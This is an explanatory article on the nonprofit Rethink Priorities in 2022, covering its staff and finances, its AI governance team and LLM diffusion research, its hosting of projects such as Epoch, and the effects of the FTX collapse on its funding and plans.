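# Rethink Priorities in 2022: the growth of its AI governance work and the collapse of FTX

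## What Rethink Priorities was in 2022, and how the year is documented

Rethink Priorities (RP) is a nonprofit research organisation that advises grantmakers and charities on where their money and effort would do the most good. Its staff work remotely on subjects ranging from farmed shrimp welfare to the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). In 2022 RP roughly doubled its staff, built up an AI governance team and began to host outside projects. That November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, which also brought down a foundation that had been one of RP's important funders.

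RP belongs to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Many people in the movement also hold to longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a key moral priority. The Global Priorities Institute's *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022* gives a stronger version, roughly that the most cost-effective ways to do good are those that influence the very far future, thousands or even millions of years ahead. RP's AI work was part of its "Longtermism" department.

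The two funders that matter most to this story are Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was a large grantmaker and RP's main client. Its co-chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that it recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022, up from roughly $400 million the year before. The FTX Future Fund was a longtermist grantmaking fund financed by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and other FTX principals. It lasted only from February to November 2022. In a mid-year update, Rethink Priorities (2022) listed both among its funders, along with three smaller grantmakers and individual donors.

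### From a six-month experiment to 58 staff

Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford had thought about starting a research organisation for some years, and their first request for funding failed. In 2018 they started Rethink Priorities (RP) with $12,500 of their own money, planning to try it for six months, according to RP's year-in-review post (Rethink Priorities, 2022). RP began under the fiscal sponsorship of another charity, Rethink Charity. A fiscal sponsor gives a project its legal and tax status and handles its administration, usually for a fee. In 2019 the team grew and worked mainly on animal welfare, which it thought was neglected and offered many easy opportunities for progress. That work attracted money from Open Philanthropy and others, and in 2020 RP became a separate legal entity.

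The table sets RP's own yearly figures beside its tax returns. Full-time equivalents (FTE) add up part-time posts into full-time ones.

| Year | Staff (FTE) | Spending, as RP gave it | Spending, tax return | Time on animal welfare | Time on longtermism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16 (13) | $833,000 forecast; later "~$750,000" | $485,215 | 72% | 8% |
| 2021 | 28 (24.75) | about $2.1M | $2,030,457 | 61% | 23% |
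| 2022 | 58 (55) | about $7.5M forecast | $7,734,979 | 36% | 36% |

The staff counts and time shares for the first two years come from Rethink Priorities (2020) and Rethink Priorities (2021), annual reviews that also asked for donations. The tax-return totals come from *Rethink Priorities*, a page in ProPublica's database of charity filings. The figure in the 2020 return is probably low because RP became independent partway through the year, and Rethink Charity would have recorded the earlier months' finances.

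Rethink Priorities (RP) doubled its staff between 2021 and 2022, while its spending nearly quadrupled. Spending grew faster partly because people who joined during 2021 drew a full year's pay only in 2022. RP's *Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* for 2022 shows the rest of the difference. Salaries rose from $1.34 million to $4.64 million, and miscellaneous fees for services from about $180,000 to $870,000. Travel rose from $4,080 to $597,002, in a year when RP held a staff retreat and several conferences. In a 2023 retrospective, RP wrote that it had "roughly tripled in size" in 2022. Its own counts of permanent staff show a doubling, so the larger figure may include contractors and the staff of hosted projects.

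RP made 32 permanent hires in 2022, from a few thousand applications. Rethink Priorities (2022) named 31 of them on a page about the year's recruits. Seven joined operations, six global health, five animal welfare and four AI governance. Three each joined the second longtermist team, the executive office and the new Special Projects program, which runs operations for hosted projects. Another 13 people came as temporary fellows.

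### How the research time divided

Rethink Priorities reported that animal welfare and longtermism each took 36% of its research time in 2022. Global health and development took 17%, and another 10% went to surveys and studies of the EA movement. Longtermism's share was 27% in the first half of the year, according to the Rethink Priorities update, so it was probably more than 40% in the second. Animal welfare's share fell, but the amount of work did not, because every team had added researchers.

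The 36% for longtermism covers more than AI. Of the 19 people in that department in November, counting fellows and contractors, 12 worked on AI governance and strategy. If time was divided in proportion to headcount, AI took a little under a quarter of RP's research. The next year's figures fit that estimate. In *Rethink Priorities' 2023 Summary, 2024 Strategy, and Funding Gaps*, RP's chief strategy analyst Kieran Greig (kierangreig, 2023) put AI at 23% of resources and the rest of the former longtermist work at 10%.

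Animal welfare was still the most established department. Its largest project, the Moral Weight Project, tried to estimate how much welfare different species are capable of, so that a funder could compare money spent on chickens with money spent on shrimp or, potentially, on people. Twelve academic contractors reviewed 95 traits across 11 species. The department also published on black soldier flies, which farms raise for food and feed, and advised Open Philanthropy on farmed animals. The global health team completed 15 projects, on questions such as whether large cash prizes spur innovation and how the World Health Organization vets medicines. Rethink Priorities could point to at least one specific result of this work: Open Philanthropy had recommended that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, add weather forecasting to a study of digital advice for farmers, and was willing to pay for it.

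### Research on commission

RP describes itself as partly a consultancy, meaning that at a client's request it may produce an analysis that bears on a decision, run a project, provide a continuing service or lend out staff. It sends finished reports directly to the client and publishes them later, if at all. In 2022 RP did about a third of its roughly 60 research pieces this way, chiefly for Open Philanthropy. It also intended some of the other pieces to influence Open Philanthropy's decisions. RP wrote that, counting both groups, influencing this funder was the route to impact it pursued most often.

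There is a good case for commissioned research. Rethink Priorities reported that, in interviews the year before, some of the people it hoped to help had complained that it spent a lot of time on analysis that didn't end up mattering to any particular decision. A commission removes most of that risk because the report has a reader with a decision to make and the money to act on it.

The argument against this arrangement is that when the main client is also a main funder, the researchers lose both their income and their audience if it changes its mind. RP's leaders called the share of commissioned work acceptable, but they also wanted more clients and warned against relying on "just a few or one funder". This worry predated the FTX collapse and continued after 2022. In a public question session in November 2021, an RP staff member argued for individual donations, saying that institutional funders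 have specific wishes that do not always match what the wider community needs. A late-2023 appeal from Rethink Priorities (2023) described a fight to survive as an "intellectually independent" organisation.

It is unclear whether commissioned work made up only a third of the output. A third of 60 pieces is 20, but the global health team said it produced at least 14 reports for funders, 12 of them for Open Philanthropy, and the survey department reported more than 15 substantial paid commissions over twelve months. Either the count of 60 leaves out most of the survey work or the commissioned share was higher than a third.

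In the Rethink Priorities accounts, fees from clients, mostly for research, came to $1.24 million in 2022, about a tenth of revenue. Contributions made up nearly all the rest. So although RP did a third of its pieces as a consultancy, it was funded mainly by grants, some of them from the funders it was advising. The rise in recorded fees, from $81,599 in 2021, is largely an effect of bookkeeping, because RP counts a fee as revenue when it delivers the work. Clients paid RP $1.10 million during 2021 and only $0.59 million during 2022.

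### The year-in-review post and the accounts

Most of what an outsider can learn about RP's 2022 comes from one long post, *Rethink Priorities' 2022 Impact, 2023 Strategy, and Funding Gaps*. Greig published it on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on 25 November 2022, two weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The post is both a report and a fundraising appeal. Its opening summary includes the sums RP wanted to raise, and later sections include reasons to fund RP and instructions for donating.

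That affects what was included, though it does not make the figures wrong. Accomplishments fill many pages and failures almost none. One reader asked in the comments what had not gone well, and gave a much-delayed insect welfare project as an example. The 2023 retrospective did include a list of mistakes, and in it Rethink Priorities wrote that it would have liked stronger project management in place before it scaled up in 2022.

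The post's financial totals are forecasts because the year had five weeks left. RP has since published its tax returns and audited accounts on a web page called *Transparency*.

| | Forecast, November 2022 | Audited accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $12M | $12,759,144 |
| Spending | about $7.5M | $7,734,979 |
| Assets at year end | about $10.3M, leaving out unpaid pledges | $11,526,295, of which $10,589,097 in cash |

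The forecasts were close, with actual revenue about 6% higher and spending about 3% higher. The gap in assets was larger, at $1.2 million, but most of it was money that donors and clients still owed RP, and the forecast had left out pledges. Cash was within 3% of the forecast. Both the forecasts and the actual figures include the projects RP hosted, so neither is the cost of RP's own research. Donors had restricted $7.6 million of the $10.4 million in net assets to named areas or projects. The largest restricted amount, $2.7 million, was for AI and related topics.

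The official documents are of little use for anything beyond totals. The accounts divide spending into programs, management and fundraising, with no breakdown by cause, so they can't be used to confirm the 36% for longtermism or any other share. Readers have to rely on RP's assurance that money followed time "fairly closely". The auditors' notes still describe research "mainly on improving the welfare and lives of nonhuman animals", which was no longer true. In the 2022 tax return, as copied on Intellispect's *Rethink Priorities* page, the entry for animal welfare repeats the text about global poverty word for word. The return also lists 33 employees, while RP counted 58 permanent staff. The most likely reason is that a count from American payroll forms leaves out people who work abroad, though the return gives no explanation.

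The post's list of work has limits, most of which RP states in the footnotes. It starts in November 2021, when the previous review came out, so it covers more than the calendar year. For the longtermist teams, it includes some things that staff did outside RP's projects and hours. It also leaves out a good deal, especially longtermist work, because the information was confidential or RP thought it could be dangerous if misused. Much of the commissioned work on AI governance and global health was not yet public. Funders' records don't reliably fill the gap, since Open Philanthropy typically does not publish pages for contractor agreements.

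There is even less evidence on whether the research changed anything. In 2021 RP interviewed leaders of organisations that used its work or that it hoped would use it, and published a rough tally. By that tally, RP had improved at least one important decision for about half of the organisations, had not been useful in the way it hoped to a quarter, and had not yet produced anything relevant to the remaining quarter. It repeated the interviews in autumn 2022 and began estimating internally how much funding its projects had influenced relative to their cost. The year-in-review post contains no results from the new interviews or the estimates.

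## Team reports and grant records: AI governance and hosted projects

RP started its AI Governance and Strategy (AIGS) team around the last quarter of 2021, at the request of what Greig called "key stakeholders in the EA community". The team studies policies, institutions and company practices that could reduce catastrophic risks from AI. By November 2022 it had grown to 12 people.

Open Philanthropy probably paid for most of this. In July 2021 it recommended a contract for AI governance research, worth $612,185 after a revision in March 2022. That month it also recommended $2,728,319 over two years to expand the work, or about $1.36 million a year. If AI took a little under a quarter of RP's resources in 2022, the team cost at most about $1.8 million, so one year of the second grant could have covered three-quarters of it. RP wrote that a lack of money had not notably held back its longtermist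 department that year, while other departments turned away good applicants mostly because they lacked funds.

Open Philanthropy also expected to use the research, and said it funded the contract because RP's work might help inform its own strategy for AI policy grants. Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy officer who investigated the contract, later helped RP design a survey of AI governance specialists. For 2023, RP planned to set the team's priorities based on its own judgement and the wishes of Open Philanthropy and other key stakeholders. The grant records are good evidence of how much money the team had and what it was for, but they contain nothing about results. They are also not fully independent of RP, since RP staff reviewed the contract's page before it was published.

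### What the team produced

In November 2022 the team listed twelve ongoing projects, one for every member. Its members had published four posts, only two of them about AI governance. One was an argument about how to avoid a catastrophe from advanced AI, and the other was a reading list on competition law. The remaining two posts gave advice on writing summaries and on research careers. The team had also worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, on a platform where people in the field could share documents too sensitive to publish. The team had published little, though most of its staff had been there for less than a year.

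The largest event was the Long-term AI Strategy Retreat in September 2022, which about 35 researchers and practitioners attended. The organisers surveyed attendees' views beforehand, ran seminars to give everyone the same background, and surveyed them again at the end on about 30 strategic questions. On average, attendees rated the retreat many times more valuable than what they would otherwise have done, and they wanted another within 6 to 12 months. They had chosen to attend, however, and gave their ratings before anyone could know whether the discussions would change their work. RP did not publish the scores or the number of respondents. It reported that attendees had formed discussion groups and had approached people outside the retreat with project ideas.

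The most substantial public study is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* by Ben Cottier, who did most of the work during a fellowship with the AIGS team. It examines how an advanced AI model spreads from its first developer to others, which affects how many organisations might one day build very powerful systems and how fiercely they would compete. The study covers GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, and eight similar models. Cottier estimated when the developers finished each model, what it cost and how many people worked on it. Cottier also traced how the developers obtained what they needed, for instance by copying GPT-3's design or making small improvements to published methods.

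DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's release. It already had the engineers and the computing power, and seems to have been held back by not realising that such models were useful and improved predictably with size. Deliberately replicating GPT-3 took 23 months by Cottier's count, ending with Meta's release of OPT-175B. The only other deliberate attempt Cottier knew of, by the independent group EleutherAI, had not succeeded. Meta's replication was much cheaper than the original. The ranges in brackets are Cottier's 90% confidence intervals.

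| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12M ($5M–$33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M–$2.3M) |
| Total computing cost, including trials | $49M ($15M–$130M) | $6M ($4M–$10M) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Better chips explain part of the fall, and Cottier thought that published methods and free software also made the task easier. Even so, access to computing power was the main obstacle to building such a model, followed by finding people with the right experience. Cottier estimated that computing cost 16 times as much as labour for an average project, with a range of 3 to 81 times. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, state laboratory, independent group or very small company had publicly built a GPT-3-like model without a better-funded partner.

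Cottier had two main policy recommendations for governments and others trying to slow dangerous AI progress. The first was to focus on computing power more than on data or algorithms. The second was to intervene while companies are developing a model, because running a finished model at the largest practical scale costs only about a fifth as much as developing it. Cottier also recommended that leading developers spend more on information security and avoid releasing large new datasets openly.

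How far this applies to later systems depends on whether they resemble language models and spread in the same way. Cottier argued that they might, especially if transformative AI arrives within about ten years, and that the history would be useful even if they did not. In the *Conclusion and Bibliography* (2022) of the series, Cottier acknowledged that the data were uncertain and the cases few. Cottier believed the recommendations were probably worth adopting but needed more thought first.

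Another of the team's projects also concerned computing power, looking at ways to monitor or restrict who owns and uses AI chips. It led to further work: Open Philanthropy later gave $154,801 for research on security features built into hardware, and in 2023 RP published a report on the smuggling of AI chips into China. According to RP's tax return for 2023, The Times mentioned that report prominently, senior US policymakers took an interest in the chip research, and its authors received requests for briefings. This is the best evidence that work the team had under way in 2022 influenced policy, but it shows only that policymakers were interested, and it comes from RP itself.

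The other policy projects went more slowly. Research on whether countries, particularly the US and China, could agree on AI safety measures led to two publications by Oliver Guest in 2023. In June 2023 the team was still assessing safety bounties, which are payments to people who find safety problems in an AI system. It was also building a database of AI policies that the US government could adopt in the near or medium term. The database would include each policy's expected effects and how much longtermists agreed on it.

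### The research that stayed private

In December 2022 Vasco Grilo, a reader of the year-in-review post, asked for details of the commissioned work that RP had not published, or for made-up examples if necessary. Greig replied with real examples from the post's appendix. The global health examples were finished reports, but the AI governance examples were ongoing projects, so the reply did not show what that team had completed for clients. Grilo apologised for missing the appendix and suggested that RP publish the research anyway, even if only as short summaries with links to the reports. Grilo excluded dangerous information from this suggestion and hoped that little of the work contained any.

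Besides confidentiality and the risk of misuse, RP kept some work private because it was so quick and specific that preparing it for publication would not have been worth the time. RP also admitted that commissioned work had left it with a backlog of reports it wanted to publish. A year later Greig wrote that a little over half of RP's research was not public, and attributed this to client confidentiality or a lack of capacity to publish. Grilo's proposal would help where capacity was the reason, but not where a client wanted confidentiality. The AIGS team did share some drafts and private papers on request, but this only helped people who already knew to ask.

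### From the AIGS team to a separate institute

By June 2023, after a year and a half of work, the team of 11 thought it had covered too many subjects and narrowed its work to four: computing power, China, the practices of AI companies, and US regulation. It wanted shorter projects and faster publication, with each person doing one major project at a time. It also moved some effort from companies to governments, and from general questions of strategy to advice that someone could use immediately. It made these changes partly because public and government concern about AI had grown faster than it expected, which created opportunities to influence policy and made long strategic studies go out of date. Most of these shifts were modest, and the team expected that it might reverse some of them. Several would have applied to the 2022 list of twelve projects regardless of outside events.

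Later in 2023 the team became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank with its own website. *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* describes a mix of long research projects and quick briefings for decision-makers, some public and some not. Despite the new name, IAPS described itself as fiscally sponsored by RP and accountable to RP's board. Peter Wildeford, who co-founded both RP and IAPS, said in May 2024 that the AI governance staff were now working under a banner better placed to have the impact RP wanted.

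*Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support* records a further Open Philanthropy grant of $2,916,898, dated January 2024, shortly before the two years of the 2022 grant would have run out. Open Philanthropy added $828,049 in April 2024, bringing its total for this line of work, including the three earlier awards, to about $7.2 million. The renewal counts in the team's favour because the funder had read the private reports as well as the public ones, but it does not show which work the funder found useful.

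In November 2025 Rethink Priorities announced that IAPS would become a fully separate organisation in 2026. It said both sides expected to do more good apart, partly because they needed different kinds of operational support. RP was already planning a new AI Strategy team for 2026, and a reader asked why it would rebuild something it had just let go. RP answered that IAPS worked mainly on policy in Washington, which left room for research on other questions about advanced AI and for helping new organisations start. It asked for $270,000 to establish the team and $525,000 to run it at full scale. Applications to lead the team, advertised in Rethink Priorities' *AI Strategy Team Lead*, closed on 8 February 2026, and Greig also invited expressions of interest from analysts.

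### How RP hosts a project

RP launched its Special Projects program in July 2022 and announced it on 21 September. It thought that what some promising areas lacked was no longer research but organisations able to use the available funding well. RP had grown quickly and considered administration one of its strengths, so it offered to handle administration for others. The announcement (Rethink Priorities, 2022) described fiscal sponsorship for outside groups and incubation for projects that RP started itself.

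A group that has funding, or expects to get some, applies for fiscal sponsorship by submitting a form, and RP judges whether the project fits its mission. RP's other longtermist team helped assess more than 20 applications in 2022. If RP accepts, both sides sign an agreement. The group then doesn't need to set up its own charity, because donors can give to RP, which holds the project's money, keeps its accounts and deals with tax. RP can also employ the project's staff through its American or British legal entity and help them with visas.

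Rethink Priorities (RP) explained in 2023 that the founders of a hosted project keep their autonomy, while RP provides "fiduciary oversight", meaning it must ensure that the project uses charitable money properly. The founders must obey the law and RP's employment policies, including those on harassment and conflicts of interest. They must also raise their own funds. RP coordinates and reviews grant applications but doesn't write them or speak to funders on a project's behalf.

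In 2022, RP said that each project's budget would include a line for the Special Projects team's costs, but it didn't give a fee rate. Its current *Special Projects* page lists a usual starting fee of 14% for new projects, with the final rate depending on a project's size and complexity.

The first sponsored project was Epoch, a research group that forecasts the development of transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact as large as the industrial revolution's. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, and the other researchers decided what to study and were responsible for the quality of their forecasts. One early paper found that the size of machine learning models had grown in different patterns for models that process images and models that process language. RP supplied Epoch's legal and financial base, was accountable for how it spent its grants, and helped run its first hiring round. The AIGS team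 gave advice.

RP's own staff lead incubated projects. The Special Projects team helps them set up each project, which either closes or becomes independent when the incubation period ends. RP did not always distinguish consistently between incubated and fiscally sponsored projects. In September 2022 it listed Unjournal, an open platform for research on global priorities, and EA Market Testing, which studied how best to promote effective giving, as incubated. Two months later it called both fiscally sponsored. IAPS also has features of both categories. RP says it incubated the institute, which calls itself fiscally sponsored but answers to RP's board.

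The other early incubated projects were the AI strategy retreat, EA Pathfinder and Condor Camp. EA Pathfinder advised mid-career people who wanted to move into effective altruism work. Condor Camp was a 10-day retreat in July and August 2022 that introduced 13 Brazilian university students to effective altruism and longtermism. RP chose the students for achievements such as medals in international science olympiads.

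### Activity and effects

By the end of 2023, the program had supported 11 projects, according to Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*. One of them was Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI models for deceptive behaviour and joined in 2023. The program had added 71 people to the hosted projects' staff, 42 of whom it recruited itself, and obtained 20 visas. It had run eight events with 219 attendees in total.

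The hosted projects' direct costs came to $5.1 million, but RP's documents give different periods for that sum. The program's page counts from the launch in 2022, while the 2023 tax return gives the same figure for 2023 alone. The return also lists the program's expenses for that year as $3.4 million, which would make more sense if the $5.1 million covered the longer period. By the end of 2025, the *Special Projects* page listed 15 projects and $19.7 million in costs. Completed hiring rounds had risen from 4 to 16 in two years, but the number of people the program had recruited itself was still 42, most likely because nobody had updated it.

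All of these are counts of activity. Hosted projects spent the $5.1 million and were supposed to raise most of it themselves, so the figure measures how much money RP administered, not how much good came of it. The visas are a little different, because each one let somebody take up a job, but RP doesn't estimate how many of these people would have got a visa without its help.

Condor Camp has the best-documented effects of any case from 2022. RP surveyed the students before and after the camp, and their interest in effective altruism and AI safety had increased considerably. Three months later, at least seven of the 13 had done something RP considered valuable, such as founding the first effective altruism group at a Brazilian university or reaching the final stages of a competitive program. The follow-up makes this stronger evidence than the AI retreat's exit survey, but there was no comparison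 group, and students with olympiad medals tend to do well in competitive programs anyway.

The evidence that sponsorship helped the projects is mostly testimony. Sevilla wrote that Epoch could not have managed its hiring rounds without the program, which had freed hundreds of hours of staff time. Chris Akin of Apollo Research said that RP's help had let it launch far more quickly. RP selected these statements for its own website, though they come from the people best placed to know. Epoch and Apollo Research have both since left RP's sponsorship. In its *Impact Report 2025*, Epoch described new databases of AI data centres and was raising $3 million. Its survival after leaving suggests that RP hosted a viable organisation, but another sponsor might have served it equally well.

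Whether projects will pay the fees is a further test of the service, since they could look elsewhere if they found it poor value. Truthful AI, a research group on deception in language models, moved to RP from another sponsor. Its director, Owain Evans, wrote that without RP the group would have lost considerable time setting up or finding a different host, if it could have found one at all. By the end of 2025 RP had received 195 expressions of interest, up from 66 two years earlier, and it reported that the fees covered the program's costs.

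## The crisis statement and the budget: what the FTX collapse changed

### The collapse in November 2022

On 10 November 2022 the FTX Future Fund's team resigned. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in a public statement that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many it had already committed. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Federal prosecutors later accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers to cover losses at a hedge fund, Alameda Research, according to a news summary by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023). Some researchers never received money the Future Fund had promised them, and others tried to pay back their grants without waiting to be ordered to.

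Open Philanthropy also acted on 10 November, pausing most new commitments to longtermist work until it could decide how selective to be, which it expected to take about a month. Projects that had relied on the Future Fund would now turn to Open Philanthropy, so it would have to refuse a larger share of applications. Its own capital had also shrunk over the year, partly because Meta's share price had fallen. It made exceptions for urgent grants very likely to meet the new standard. It also promised to honour existing commitments, which protected the two-year grant for RP's AI governance team. Open Philanthropy expected no immediate change to its global health funding, the source of most of the RP global health team's commissions.

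In the comments, readers disagreed about what Open Philanthropy owed to projects that had just lost their funder. One argued that extra money would now be unusually effective, because these projects had already passed the Future Fund's vetting and still had their staff. Another, who suggested three-month grants to help people move on, replied that a Future Fund grant didn't prove a project was worth continuing and that some projects might never find a new funder.

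### The leadership statement

RP's executives and board responded on 23 November. In *Rethink Priorities’ Leadership Statement on the FTX situation*, Wildeford, Davis and colleagues wrote that RP was financially and legally stable and did not plan to lay off staff or cut pay, but that the collapse had hurt its long-term outlook and its ability to keep growing. The General Longtermism, Special Projects and Surveys teams had based their strategies partly on FTX money, whether it went to RP or to others in the movement. RP mostly stopped hiring for these teams, but went ahead with one Special Projects round it had already started so that it could assess and take on new hosted projects.

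The pause was meant as a delay for the longtermist teams. Wildeford told a commenter that RP had planned to open some longtermism research positions in December and now expected to do so later in 2023. The budget Greig published two days after the statement included about three longtermism hires even in the scenario where RP did not grow.

RP had partly prepared for such a loss. When forecasting its income, it had always treated promised cryptocurrency donations as less reliable than other gifts because the market was so volatile. In August 2022, as one of its regular crisis exercises, it simulated losing its FTX funding. RP said it had no inside information and chose this scenario because the funding was important to it and cryptocurrency projects often fail. It did not say what the exercise involved or what changed afterwards. These precautions seem to have protected RP's budget more than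 its plans. It could keep paying everyone, but three months after the exercise, three teams still had strategies that relied partly on FTX.

The leaders also wrote that, in hindsight, they could have done more to share their risk assessments with the rest of the movement. A warning might have led other groups to spend promised money more cautiously. It would not have exposed the fraud, because RP based its assessments on how often cryptocurrency businesses fail. The leaders doubted that any change in how they assess donors would have caught it. Former Alameda employees described more specific concerns in the comments under the statement by Beckstead and colleagues. Their worries about Bankman-Fried's management dated back to a dispute at Alameda in 2018, though they disagreed about some of the details.

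RP offered to tell other organisations how it was handling the legal risk, though it could not give them legal advice. It also advertised for new board members to improve its financial and legal oversight.

### The dispute over condemning fraud

Readers of the statement argued most about the sentence in which RP's leaders condemned "unequivocally and in the strongest possible terms" any potential fraud or misuse of customer funds at FTX.

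Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, objected in the comments. Habryka thought there had very likely been serious fraud at FTX and that it deserved condemnation, but argued that fraud is a broad category and that nobody yet knew everything that had happened. A junior employee might have broken a rule by accident, or regulators might have left the company with no fully legal option. Habryka argued that if RP later defended someone in such a situation, readers who had taken the sentence literally would feel betrayed. Habryka also doubted that the leaders believed what they had written, since people in the movement had often discussed cases where deception is justified, such as lying to protect someone from persecution. Habryka thought it would have been better to condemn specific conduct and admit uncertainty about the rest.

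Several people replied that the sentence covered only what had happened at FTX. Habryka accepted this but thought it made little difference while so much about FTX was unknown. Another commenter defended the wording because journalists may quote any sentence of a public statement on its own, so each one has to represent the organisation's view fairly by itself. The same commenter argued that a carefully qualified sentence would have made RP sound less upset than it was. Others expected almost everyone to read the sentence as a condemnation of taking billions of dollars from customers.

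Habryka was right that RP could have been more precise, and it could easily have condemned only the misuse of customers' money. It is less clear whether the wording did any harm. One commenter who had read an earlier draft thought the condemnation was the least interesting part of the post, but regretted not questioning the phrase "strongest possible terms" before publication. Habryka agreed that the post contained useful information and was better than silence.

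### The General Longtermism team

Within RP, the General Longtermism team was the most exposed to the collapse. RP had set it up largely to work with the Future Fund on "megaprojects", projects that could spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on reducing existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential). The fund said in its launch announcement that it planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022, and possibly up to $1 billion, and that it was particularly keen on projects that could grow very large.

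The team's leader, Linch Zhang, reviewed its first year in a post for Rethink Priorities soon after the collapse. From January to November 2022, the team averaged about five full-time equivalents and spent about $721,000. Of this, $542,000 was direct costs, mostly pay, and $179,000 was its share of RP's operations. The team gathered a few hundred project ideas from existing lists and conversations with experts, then cut them to just over 100. Staff quickly scored each idea on its possible impact, feasibility, risk of harm, cost and fit with the team's strengths. They then wrote short studies, each taking about ten hours, of ideas that scored well, divided the scorers or looked interesting for other reasons. They had planned to write 20 before reviewing their approach, and had finished 13 when FTX collapsed.

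Some of this work was still useful. One researcher had followed up the case for using ultraviolet light to kill airborne germs indoors, and helped the campaign group 1Day Sooner produce a report on indoor air quality with recommendations for funders. The scoring model was less useful, because most megaprojects became unaffordable just as it was nearly ready for outsiders to use. Zhang had also spent part of the year looking for someone to lead work on shelters for surviving a global catastrophe. By December Zhang thought building them was no longer worth the cost, because there was less money and advanced AI might arrive fairly soon.

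Zhang estimated that the money available to effective altruism had fallen to a quarter of its level at the start of the year, because technology shares had dropped and FTX had collapsed. This was a rough personal impression, and Zhang had not modelled it in detail or consulted large funders. The estimate was of the money the movement could expect to have, which can fall without an equal cut in grants. Open Philanthropy recommended more money in 2022 than in 2021 and still expected to spend billions on longtermist work over the coming decades. Even so, a much smaller fall would have ruled out most projects that needed hundreds of millions a year.

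The collapse of FTX was one of several reasons for the team to change direction. It had already begun moving towards smaller projects because good ones were easier to find, and some people had criticised the whole idea of megaprojects. The team still had enough money from sources other than FTX to last until the end of 2023.

Zhang saw two main options. The team could keep researching new longtermist projects, with more attention to small, cost-effective ones, or it could join the AI Governance and Strategy team and study how to prevent an AI catastrophe. Returning to megaprojects in some revised form was possible but unlikely. Zhang also thought the collapse might have revealed weaknesses in the movement that needed research.

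In the end the team stayed separate and took the name Existential Security. It spent 2023 researching projects and looking for outside founders to run them. By November, according to Rethink Priorities, the team had decided to run projects itself instead, and it wanted $15,000 to write up what it had learned, including what had happened to 20 project ideas. By May 2024 Rethink Priorities no longer listed any staff under Existential Security.

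The collapse also affected people outside RP. Separately from the job at RP, Zhang had been one of the people who recommended grants for the Future Fund, and had recommended 16 grants to 10 individuals and groups. The legal and moral status of that money was now uncertain. Zhang apologised for the trouble this had caused the recipients and tried to contact them all.

### Runway and the funding gap

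In the year-in-review post, Greig estimated RP's "funding gap", meaning the money RP still needed to raise to end a year with 18 months of spending in reserve. A gap of $5.3 million therefore did not mean that RP expected to run out of money.

| | No growth | Moderate growth | High growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing | Same as budgeted | About 25% growth in 2023 | 30–40 hires a year in 2023 and 2024 |
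| Gap to end of 2022 | $5.3M | $8.3M | $13.0M |
| Gap to end of 2023 | $12.7M | $20.0M | $28.5M |

For these estimates, RP raised its existing costs by 15%, mainly to allow for inflation and higher pay. It left out hosted projects and likely future income. The gaps to the end of 2023 are so large because they assume a year of spending with no new income. But RP was renewing several major grants, and the results could reduce the gap in some areas by a million dollars or more.

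A simpler measure is how long the existing money would last. RP expected to spend $7.5 million in 2022 and end the year with $10.3 million. At that rate of spending, the money would last about 16 months, or 14 months if costs rose by 15%. To hold 18 months of reserves at the higher cost, RP would have needed $12.9 million, which leaves a gap of $2.6 million, half the published figure.

The published totals don't reproduce the $5.3 million gap for at least two reasons. The totals for both assets and spending included hosted projects, which RP excluded when it calculated the gap. Donors had also restricted much of the money to particular areas or projects, so RP could not use it to cover shortfalls elsewhere. RP did not publish enough detail to show how much each factor contributed to the difference.

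The gap figures allow a rough estimate of RP's position without hosted projects. With no growth, the gap widens by $7.4 million between the end of 2022 and the end of 2023, which should be about one year's costs. Eighteen months of reserves would then be $11.1 million. A gap of $5.3 million therefore implies that RP was counting on about $5.8 million, or nine months of spending. The last column of the next table gives the same estimate for each established area.

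| Area | No-growth gap, end of 2022 | No-growth gap, end of 2023 | Implied reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | $1.4M | $3.7M | about 11 months |
| Longtermism | $0.7M | $3.4M | about 15 months |
| Global health and development | $1.8M | $3.2M | about 3 months |
| Surveys and EA movement research | $1.2M | $2.1M | about 2 months |

Longtermism was the area most exposed to FTX, yet it had the smallest funding gap of the four areas. Greig explained that RP had built up more restricted grants for it than for the others. The global health gap was probably less serious than the figure suggests, because the funder that had previously covered all of that department's costs was considering a renewal. The survey team was turning down large commissions because clients wanted results sooner than it could hire people, and it lacked the funds to expand in advance or even to be sure of keeping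 its current size.

Greig wrote that RP had enough reserves to survive the loss of the Future Fund, but that it would have to delay some of its most promising new projects until it found other funders.

### FTX money and clawbacks

RP's leaders did not say in their statement how much FTX-related money RP had received or expected. The Future Fund had recommended one grant of $700,000 to RP, for research and projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects. There seems to be no published figure for how much of that grant RP received before the collapse, or for the total from all FTX-related sources. It is also unclear whether the reserves in RP's budget included any of this money.

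The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, was more open. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) disclosed a $1.25 million grant and a plan to return all of it, because ARC believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. The decision was easier for ARC than for many others because it had not spent most of the grant and had other supporters willing to replace it.

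RP's lawyers were looking into clawbacks, legal demands, usually made in a bankruptcy, for the return of money already paid out. Molly, a member of Open Philanthropy's legal team, quoted a court-appointed examiner's finding that FTX's bankruptcy estate had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing them. The estate's lawyers had a list of over 1,200 donations and started with the largest. They concluded that the smallest were not worth the cost of recovering, although Molly knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received letters.

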